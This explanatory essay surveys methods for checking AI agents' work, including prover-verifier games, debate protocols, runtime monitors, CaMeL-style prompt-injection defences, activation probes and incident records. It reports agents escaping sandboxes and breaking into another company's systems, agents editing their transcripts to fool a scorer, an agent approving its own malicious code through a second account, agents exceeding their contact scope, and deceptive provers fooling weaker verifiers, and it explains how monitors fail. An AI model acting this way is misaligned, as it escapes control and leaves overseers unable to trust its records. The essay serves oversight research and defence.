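For most of what agents do, nobody can write down a check with a known chance of exposing an error. Anil and colleagues proposed training a verifier to discover such a check, in a setup they call a prover-verifier game. The verifier, a small neural network, must answer a yes-or-no question after receiving a message from the prover, a stronger network. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover's loss is always −log p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to "yes", even if the correct answer is "no". The prover is therefore helpful when the answer is yes and deceptive when it is no.

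The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first.

| Order of play | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier sees the particular problem before choosing its rule | It can choose a rule that always gives that problem's answer, so it learns no way of checking |
| The prover commits first | The prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing |
| Both commit at once, before seeing the problem | A complete and sound check is an equilibrium, but so is ignoring the prover |
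| The verifier commits first, before seeing the problem | Every equilibrium is a complete and sound check |

A prover that moves first does better by revealing nothing than by revealing the truth. Suppose half the answers are yes. If the prover's messages reveal nothing, the verifier stays at 50% and the prover's loss is log 2, or about 0.69, on every question. If they reveal the truth, the loss is zero when the answer is yes, but when the answer is no, the verifier's probability of yes, p, falls towards zero and the loss grows without limit. If the verifier has already committed to accepting only genuine proofs, the prover can do no better than to supply one whenever it exists.

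This is a reason for an auditor to decide what will count as evidence before reading the agent's case. A rule set in advance, such as "the phone company's record must show the call", leaves less room for persuasion than a decision made after reading the trace. However, the theorem assumes that the verifier can choose a complete and sound rule. Committing to a flawed rule only shows the agent what to exploit.

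Anil and colleagues tested the idea on small images containing a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier could inspect only part of an image, so the prover's message indicated where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and searched directly for messages that would mislead it. At least 99% of its "yes" answers were still correct. Under the same attack, none of the "yes" answers were correct from a verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated. The researchers warn that high accuracy during training is a poor sign of success, because the verifier may have learned to recognise some pattern in that prover's behaviour instead of checking its message.

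### The 2024 experiment and the cost in accuracy

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the game to language models. The work is now mainly of historical interest, since it used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics. One model played both a helpful prover, rewarded for correct solutions that a smaller verifier rated as convincing, and a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers.

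Over the rounds, the sneaky prover generally needed more training to find solutions that deceived the verifier, and its errors became subtler. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. But when the researchers trained a prover only to be correct, its solutions became hard for people to follow.

Training worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable with a much smaller verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, which would be another disadvantage of correlated errors. They tested soundness against only a few kinds of trained attacker and acknowledge that there is no simple way to test it against all kinds.

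Making solutions clearer also made them less accurate, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of the 2024 prover at about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. It proposes training a solver to get the right answer and a separate translator to rewrite the solution so that a weak verifier can check it, without changing the answer. In the paper's experiment, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time and the solver with its translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained in the older way.

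The comparison used small, old models. Kim and Lee suggest the single model may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also preserves the solver's mistakes, so about 43% of the translations supported a wrong answer, and the verifier still had to catch those.

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it gives the solver's answer. Like other explanations written afterwards, a faithful translation in this sense need not include what led the solver to that answer.

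### Tests with a deceptive prover

Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and told it to argue for a wrong answer to each. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, did not know about the deception and could question Sonnet for up to 12 rounds before accepting or rejecting the answer. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

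Neither rate is a soundness bound because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the rates cover two particular strategies, while soundness concerns every prover, including one that adapts to the verifier. Haiku also followed no prescribed checks with a known chance of exposing an error, so a better strategy could succeed far more often.

The verifier sometimes accepted honest mistakes more readily than deliberate ones. The table gives results for provers that were trying to answer correctly. An answer counts as accepted only if the verifier passed it and the prover never changed it. The harder questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems.

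| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| Science | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

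Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest errors on the science questions but only 6 to 9% of its deliberate ones. The honest errors were on questions that were hard for Sonnet, and probably for Haiku too, while many of the deliberate errors were on easy questions, so the gap doesn't show that lying itself makes an error easier to catch.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its approval carried no useful information. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, believe that Haiku challenged what it partly recognised and accepted what it could not evaluate. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their analysis of the errors. A verifier can notice that one step doesn't follow from another without knowing much about the subject, but to challenge a confidently stated false claim, it needs to know the correct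 fact or be able to look it up. They also found that a stronger pair of models still did badly in one field, engineering, where the answers that Gemini accepted were right less often than the rest, though 25 questions are too few to prove much.

Sedoc and colleagues stress that the guarantees of interactive proofs do not transfer to ordinary language models, which can reject good arguments and accept bad ones. Their method also assumes that the prover honestly defends its best answer. A payment verifier that has no information about who owns a bank account is in the same position as Haiku, and asking the agent more questions will not supply that information.

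### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Another way to help a weak judge is to give the prover an opponent. In AI debate, proposed in 2018, one model defends an answer and another attacks it. The defender breaks its claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is one a person can judge directly. Breaking claims down is attractive because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a computation that is short for a model may be far too long to write out in steps a person could judge. The judge would see only one path through the argument and would rely mostly on the opponent to choose a path that exposes any error.

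In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a serious weakness that appeared when people debated physics questions under these rules. A dishonest debater could often produce a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could find the error. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and illustrated it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes.

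1. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors smaller than itself. A standard test establishes this quickly, without revealing what the factors are.
2. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no such factor below X and none above it.
3. At least one of those claims must be false. But to say which, the honest debater would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and no known method can find that out in a reasonable time.
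4. Whichever claim the honest debater disputes, the dishonest one splits it again. After 20 splits there are about a million ranges, and almost all of them really do contain no factor.

A judge who examines one range will therefore almost certainly find that the dishonest debater was right about it. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is known to be hard. The physics arguments were more worrying because they had no such giveaway. Honest arguments could also have dozens of steps, and an error in any of them might invalidate the conclusion. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side.

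They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if searching it at random would reveal a flaw if there were one. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it. The auditor of the 100 payments faces the same limit, because 20 missing calls are easy to find but a single one is hard to find.

### Prover-estimator debate

A 2025 protocol changes the opponent's job so that it no longer has to find the flaw. The current version of that work, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), calls the two players Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator.

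1. Alice breaks the claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks an estimate that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim, and a person judges the last one.

Alice earns points for identifying the direction of Bob's errors. In the factoring example, Bob can say that a factor is equally likely to be in any of the ranges. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so she can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, and her obfuscation earns her almost no points.

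**The guarantee.** Suppose the debate can go d levels deep. If Alice is honest, can answer every smaller claim and has a stable way of breaking down the problem, her expected score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where ρ measures stability. If she is dishonest, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can keep her average score to at most:

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

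Bob can make η smaller by using more computation. Training that rewards Alice for her score should then push her towards correct answers.

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumes that an argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority would require at least a sixth of all studies to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. Similarly, an argument that fails if any one of 100 steps is false has a ρ of 100. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the theorem wrong, and three of the researchers later found and fixed the error.

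Safety does not depend on stability. If Alice has only an unstable argument, she tends to lose even when she is right, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims. A more important limitation is that the guarantee against a dishonest Alice is an average over questions, so she could score low on average and still succeed with some wrong answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him through a calculation that requires the true answers. Nobody can run that calculation, so training would have to find him.

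*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on averages. In its protocol, Alice also states which smaller claims are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a smaller claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument. If Alice falsely says that two-thirds of the studies support the drug, at least a quarter of the studies she cites must not support it, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking one of those. Over d levels his chance is at least 1/ρ^d, so he needs roughly ρ^d debates to catch her. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is about 64 debates, whereas an argument with 99 parts at each level has 970,299 final claims. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does.

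Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only human judgments and no information about how people reach them. If Alice says that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, Bob must check all 50. Better debate rules will not help with such arguments, though other tools might. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which tend to depend on every step of the argument, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

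Debate also needs at least one player who tries to expose the truth, which is a strong assumption if a company distrusts both models. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes proofs with a single prover, in which the verifier consults a human expert or a database only a few times. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) notes that such proofs are impossible for arbitrary tasks of this kind, and that the earlier method works only where changing a small fraction of the expert's answers would not change the result. It tries to make the proofs more efficient by letting the verifier rewind the prover, which is easier with a model than with a person. Debate and single-prover proofs therefore both depend on robust arguments.

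### Claims that have no agreed test

An agent's run often lacks that robustness. The claim "Nothing in this run did any harm" is false if a single step did harm, so it is more like the argument with 100 necessary steps than the drug studies. A program can check every event in a run of 53, the median length in Sanayei and colleagues' tests. But someone has to decide what the program should check for, and the theory doesn't cover how to do that.

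All these theorems concern claims with a definite answer. Zhang and colleagues restrict theirs to statements that are true or false by a fixed standard, and say that their theorems do not cover contested judgments. The work on debate treats the human judge's answers to small questions as correct by definition. If judges make systematic errors, a debate can satisfy every theorem and still reproduce those errors, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as a problem they have not solved.

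"The supplier confirmed the account by telephone" is a suitable claim because the parties can agree in advance which record would settle it. "This payment is harmless" is much less suitable, because people can know all the facts and still disagree about what counts as harm. For example, paying an invoice early may help the supplier but leave the company short of money for wages. Some harms also appear only after the check is over.

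A company can replace the vague claim with a list of requirements, such as that the invoice matches an order, the supplier confirmed the account and the total is within a weekly limit. A sound procedure could then limit the chance of accepting a payment that breaks one of them. It would not stop a payment like the dishonest clerk's, which broke none of the company's rules.

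## What checking a trace can do to prevent a harmful action

Few agents face a check as strict as an interactive proof, and often nobody reads the trace until the harm is done. Taylor and colleagues divide oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The same trace can be used for both monitoring and investigation, but an investigation comes too late to stop a harmful action such as a wrongful payment.

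In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's later statement that its current monitor of written reasoning "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitor was not running at the time. Nobody can confirm OpenAI's claim, but it is plausible because a break-in that takes days involves a lot of written planning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning outperform monitors that see only the actions. Checking the traces as the agents worked could probably have prevented the break-in, but the traces only helped investigators reconstruct it afterwards.

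### Four conditions for prevention

A check can prevent a harmful action only if it runs before the action takes effect, covers every way the agent could act, can stop the action, and evaluates what the action will do.

Computer scientists have had a name since the 1970s for a component that checks every action and can refuse it, a reference monitor. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how one works with an agent. When the agent proposes a tool call t in state s, the monitor suspends the call and works out the state that would follow:

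s′ = Δ(s, t)

If the policy forbids s′, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. Otherwise the call runs and s′ becomes the new state. If the state includes the total paid to each supplier this week, the monitor can enforce a weekly limit even when the agent splits its payments.

A tool call can conceal further actions, since one command may start a program that does many things. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore intercepts each request a running program makes to the operating system and evaluates it before the system carries it out. A tool that only monitors these requests would detect a deletion after the file was gone.

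Agents can also cause harm without a tool call. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) reports that in simulated workplaces where one agent pressed another for a secret, 44% of one model's leaks were ordinary replies posted to a shared channel. A filter on tool calls would not check those replies.

Companies often read only a sample of what their agents do. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, Anthropic's monitors read only 0.2% of one category of internal traffic. All the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its rating for misalignment risk occurred in that category. If a monitor has a 0.2% chance of reading each call, it has about a 4% chance of reading at least one call in a harmful run of 20. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended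 monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest agents and is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation (observing and evaluating an action) from enforcement (blocking, changing or reversing it). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise covers blocking interventions separately from asynchronous monitoring, which reads records later. A product that "monitors every action" may observe and evaluate actions without blocking, changing or reversing any of them.

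**Consequences.** A monitor that meets the other three conditions but judges only the agent's reasoning will still let through harmful actions that are well reasoned. It will also stop some harmless actions because they are badly reasoned.

### What would have stopped the dishonest clerk

In the fifth version of the invoice payment, where the clerk confirmed a private account, the trace was authentic, valid, grounded and faithful, so even a perfect verifier of traces would have approved the payment.

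The company's rule requiring a call to the supplier did not help either, because the agent obeyed it and the clerk lied. If a program had enforced that rule by checking the phone company's records, it would have stopped the fourth version, in which no call took place. To stop the clerk, the company could have required a second call to someone else at the supplier, such as a director whose number appears in the signed contract, or confirmation from the bank that the account belongs to the supplier. Either rule relies on information that the clerk doesn't control and doesn't depend on how well the agent reasons.

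A company will usually write such a rule only after someone has thought of the fraud or fallen victim to it. Until then, it might hope that a general-purpose verifier would flag the payment as odd. Whether that hope is reasonable depends largely on how rare harmful actions are.

### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. A verifier catches 95% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest:

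- real alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. In the earlier payments example, one in twenty was real, even though the false-alarm rate was higher, because fraud was a hundred times as common as harmful actions are here. The table shows what happens if the company can lower the false-alarm rate without missing more harmful actions, assuming each alarm takes two minutes to review.

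| False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 | 334 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1 in 106 | 34 |
| 0.01% | About 110 | 1 in 12 | 4 |

According to AISI, monitoring can prevent harm by triggering an automated safeguard or by bringing in a human reviewer. The figures have different implications for each.

**Blocking.** If every alarm stops an action, the company interrupts 10,000 harmless actions a day to prevent nine or ten harmful ones. That is worthwhile if the average harm costs more than about 1,050 times as much as an interruption. For example, if clearing a wrongly stopped payment costs $5 in staff time, the average harmful payment must lose more than about $5,300 to justify blocking. Automatic blocking therefore makes sense for large transfers and database deletions, but not for looking up a telephone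 number. Longer runs are also more likely to be interrupted. An agent that makes 20 tool calls, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has an 18% chance of at least one interruption.

**Human review.** At two minutes each, 10,000 alarms would occupy about 42 people full time. The 95% detection rate is for the verifier alone. Reviewers would see roughly a thousand harmless actions for each harmful one, and if they approve some harmful actions by mistake, the combined detection rate will be lower. Anthropic's monitoring reduces the reviewers' load with a second automated stage, which leaves about 50 runs a week for people to read, according to the blog's summary.

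A second check can help a great deal. If it passes on 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, reviewers receive about 100 false alarms and eight or nine real cases a day. But this assumes that the second check errs independently of the first. Raghav tried halting an agent only when two detectors reading the same input agreed, and found no gain. The best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking runs, while the first detector alone caught 10 with the same limit on false alarms. He recommends sending alarms to a reviewer with different information.

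### Fixed rules on each tool call

Ordinary code can provide some of that different information. A program that compares an account number with a stored one never reads the trace, so its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the trace is.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a well-known design of this type. It protects agents from instructions that outsiders hide in the material the agents read. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the original design works.

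1. One language model plans the task from the user's request. It doesn't read untrusted material such as an invoice.
2. A second model reads that material and extracts values from it, such as an account number. It cannot pass instructions back to the first.
3. An interpreter, the program that carries out the plan, labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a short policy written in Python examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

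In the third version of the payment, the note demanding same-day payment would have reached only the second model, so it could not have changed the plan. A thief could still put a false account number on the invoice, but the number would carry the label "invoice", and a policy that accepts only account numbers from the supplier record would reject it. This protection makes the agent less useful. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for such agents, although an unprotected agent would probably fail some of the remaining 23% too.

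*Trident* (2026) applies the idea to a payment much like the invoice. The agent looks up a caterer in trusted vendor records, and a program then permits one payment to the account on file. A successful payment uses up the permission, so the agent cannot pay twice. If no rule covers a proposed call, the user decides whether to allow it. The system doesn't ask the language model that selected the rules to add another, because the agent could then influence its own permissions.

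Rules can also draw on evidence about the state of the world. ConfGuard, which guards agents that manage industrial maintenance, uses a model of the machine to test whether a value is physically possible, whatever its source. Similarly, an accounts department could refuse an invoice for more goods than the warehouse received. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple checks, written in a few lines of code, could also raise task success by stopping database changes that the agent could not have repaired.

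A company can also restrict what an agent can access. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm whose agent emailed clients while a manager kept pressing it to contact more people. Only 14 of the 415 contact records were eligible. The agent wrote to ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions included the eligibility rules, and in 13 of 15 when it had only a vague job description. In the worst of those 13 runs, it contacted 220 people.

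Voroshilov then tested four controls: a machine-readable statement of purpose, a contact search restricted to permitted data, a ledger comparing authorised with actual scope, and a check before each action. Each control on its own ended the unlawful contacts, but a control that failed in one run out of twenty would still have a 46% chance of no failures in 15 runs. The search was a good place for a control, because even the properly instructed agent searched for ineligible people in all 15 runs before it emailed any of them.

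A limit written only in the agent's instructions is much weaker. In a cybersecurity test, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with a partner, Claude did have access, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Any reasoning that started from the false statement could have been valid. Cutting off the connection would have kept Claude from reaching those systems, whatever it believed.

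### Where rules fail

**The rule is incomplete.** *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for such rules, acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into its policy. This happened with the dishonest clerk, because the policy did not forbid the clerk's private account.

**The source is wrong.** In Agenra's example, a compromised directory returns a wrong address even though the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. In the second version of the payment, the supplier record contained the thief's telephone number. A rule that permits payment only to accounts on file would have refused the new account at first. Someone would then have had to update the file, probably after calling the thief's number, so the company also needs a check on changes to the record. Records can also be wrong by mistake. Even when the manager applied no pressure, about a tenth of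 the people Voroshilov's agent contacted had duplicate records that disagreed about their eligibility.

**The tool is too general.** If an agent copies files with a dedicated tool, a rule can forbid uploading any copy of a confidential file. If the agent uses a general command line, the monitor receives only strings of text, and many commands can copy a file, so *Tether* (2026) can only approximate the rule. Permissions have a similar weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can leak data in a plausible message.

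A rule that requires a second person's consent fails if someone fakes that consent. The security blog describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used another account it controlled to approve the change.

**The rule depends on intent.** *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor that can only allow or refuse an action has to decide at once, using only what has happened so far. Since nobody can fully specify in advance what the user would want, such a monitor will refuse some legitimate work or release some attacks. Kairos adds a third option, holding the action and deciding later. A company could hold all payments to one supplier until Friday, when the monitor could see that ten small payments add up to a large one. The company could also use the delay to notify the supplier's director of a new account. The agent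 must be told when the monitor refuses a held action, or it will carry on as if the payment had gone out. Holding is impractical when the agent needs the result before it can continue.

### A record before any lasting change

Another approach makes the agent's reasoning a precondition for acting. *TRACE* (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence) proposes a standard record for reasoning and a rule that a system makes no lasting change without one (Chang and Chang, 2026). "Typed" means that each part of the reasoning has its own labelled field, including the claim, its premises, the evidence, the objections, anything missing and the verdict.

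A service stores a record only if it has the required form. Stored records never change, and corrections appear as new revisions. A program that acts on a record must withhold the action if the record is incomplete or unreadable. The verdict covers only how well the evidence supports the claim. The payment system still decides, under its own policy, whether to authorise a payment.

In the fourth version of the payment, the agent would have needed evidence that the supplier had confirmed the account. If it left the evidence field empty, the payment would wait. If it invented a call, the record would have the right form, and the payment system would detect the lie only if it checked for the call outside the record. In the fifth version, the record would be complete and honest, and the payment would go ahead.

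Chang and Chang anticipate the objection that their scheme is circular, since they argue that language models cannot be relied on to reason, yet allow one to fill in the record. They reply that the model only proposes entries, which other checks can then test. That works for fields such as the time of a phone call, but less well for an unstated assumption, which another language model may need to judge. They have not yet tested whether TRACE improves decisions, and they present it as a better way to explain why a system accepted something, not a better way to decide whether to accept it.

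In a simpler scheme, a tool runs only if the agent gives a reason with the call. The reason records the purpose of the call, which the action record lacks, and the agent cannot tailor it to the outcome because it writes the reason before acting. If the agent must choose the purpose from a short list, such as "look something up" or "make a change", a program can block a "lookup" that would delete a file.

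A model can make up a required reason, just as it can write an unfaithful trace. An agent that splits a payment to avoid the approval limit can give "easier bookkeeping" as its reason. Required reasons are most useful when other evidence could contradict them. For example, "deleting old files to free up space" is easy to doubt if the disk is nearly empty.

### Reading a model's internal activity

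When an agent's written reasons may be false or absent, a company with access to the model can examine its activations instead. In Raghav's experiments, an operator told an agent never to share a secret, such as an access token, and a second agent kept asking for it for up to 20 rounds. Raghav trained a probe to predict from the first agent's activations which model call would leak the secret. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, a probe that read activations during the agent's reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.93. Two language models that read the text of the same reasoning scored 0.60 and 0.36. A score of 0.36 is worse than guessing, so that model tended to rate leaking calls as safer than the others.

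This comparison favours the probe, which had learned from labelled examples while the two text monitors had not. Raghav trained a simple word-frequency classifier on the same labels, and it scored 0.86, although it read only the conversation, not the new reasoning. On fresh runs with another model, Qwen3-32B, such a classifier scored 0.96 and a probe 0.98. Most of the advantage therefore came from training on examples, and reading the activations added little. This is useful to customers of closed models, who cannot see activations.

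The probe was also impractical for halting the agent automatically, despite its high AUROC. On the fresh Qwen runs, it caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, and 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks. But it raised at least one alarm in 59% of the runs in which the agent kept refusing. A stricter threshold, which would halt only about one in twenty of those refusing runs, caught 26% of the leaking runs. Leaks made up about 2% of the calls in this test. If harmful actions were as rare as ten in a million, the looser threshold would give more than 6,000 false alarms for each correct one.

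The probe gave little advance warning, as it was much less accurate even one call before the leak. It also flagged nearly every disclosure made right after the agent read the secret, including those the rules allowed. It therefore seems to detect that the agent is about to share something, and a separate rule is needed to determine whether sharing is permitted.

Other methods try to turn activations into readable text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards more accurate reconstructions and doesn't directly reward true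 descriptions, so the researchers used independent methods to support these findings.

Written reasoning is becoming less revealing, which makes tools that translate a model's internal activity into text more urgent. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but its interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

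### Accountability after harm

A trace that failed to prevent a harm can still help establish who was responsible. After the dishonest clerk's fraud, the trace and the phone records would show when the agent called and what answer it received. Investigators would use them to identify the clerk, confirm that the agent had followed the policy, and find what the policy lacked. The company could then try to recover the money and change its rule. Signed receipts would make the evidence harder to dispute.

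Without a monitoring record, a company may be unable to confirm why an agent took a harmful action. The security blog describes an incident at Anthropic in which an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

A saved record can limit the damage from a failed safeguard. For almost a year, a setting turned off the classifiers that should have blocked dangerous biological content in the work of Anthropic's outside data contractors. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could search them afterwards, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse.

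Investigators can rely on such records only if the agent could not alter them. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. According to Henry, the agents had researched how to edit or delete their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found successful alterations, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

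*Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. A trace can show what information the agent had, especially if the action record agrees, but it is weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because the stated reasons may not be the real ones. It can also be evidence against the operator. If an agent wrote on Monday that it would split a payment to avoid approval, and the money left on Thursday, the operator will have to explain why it kept the trace but didn't act on it.
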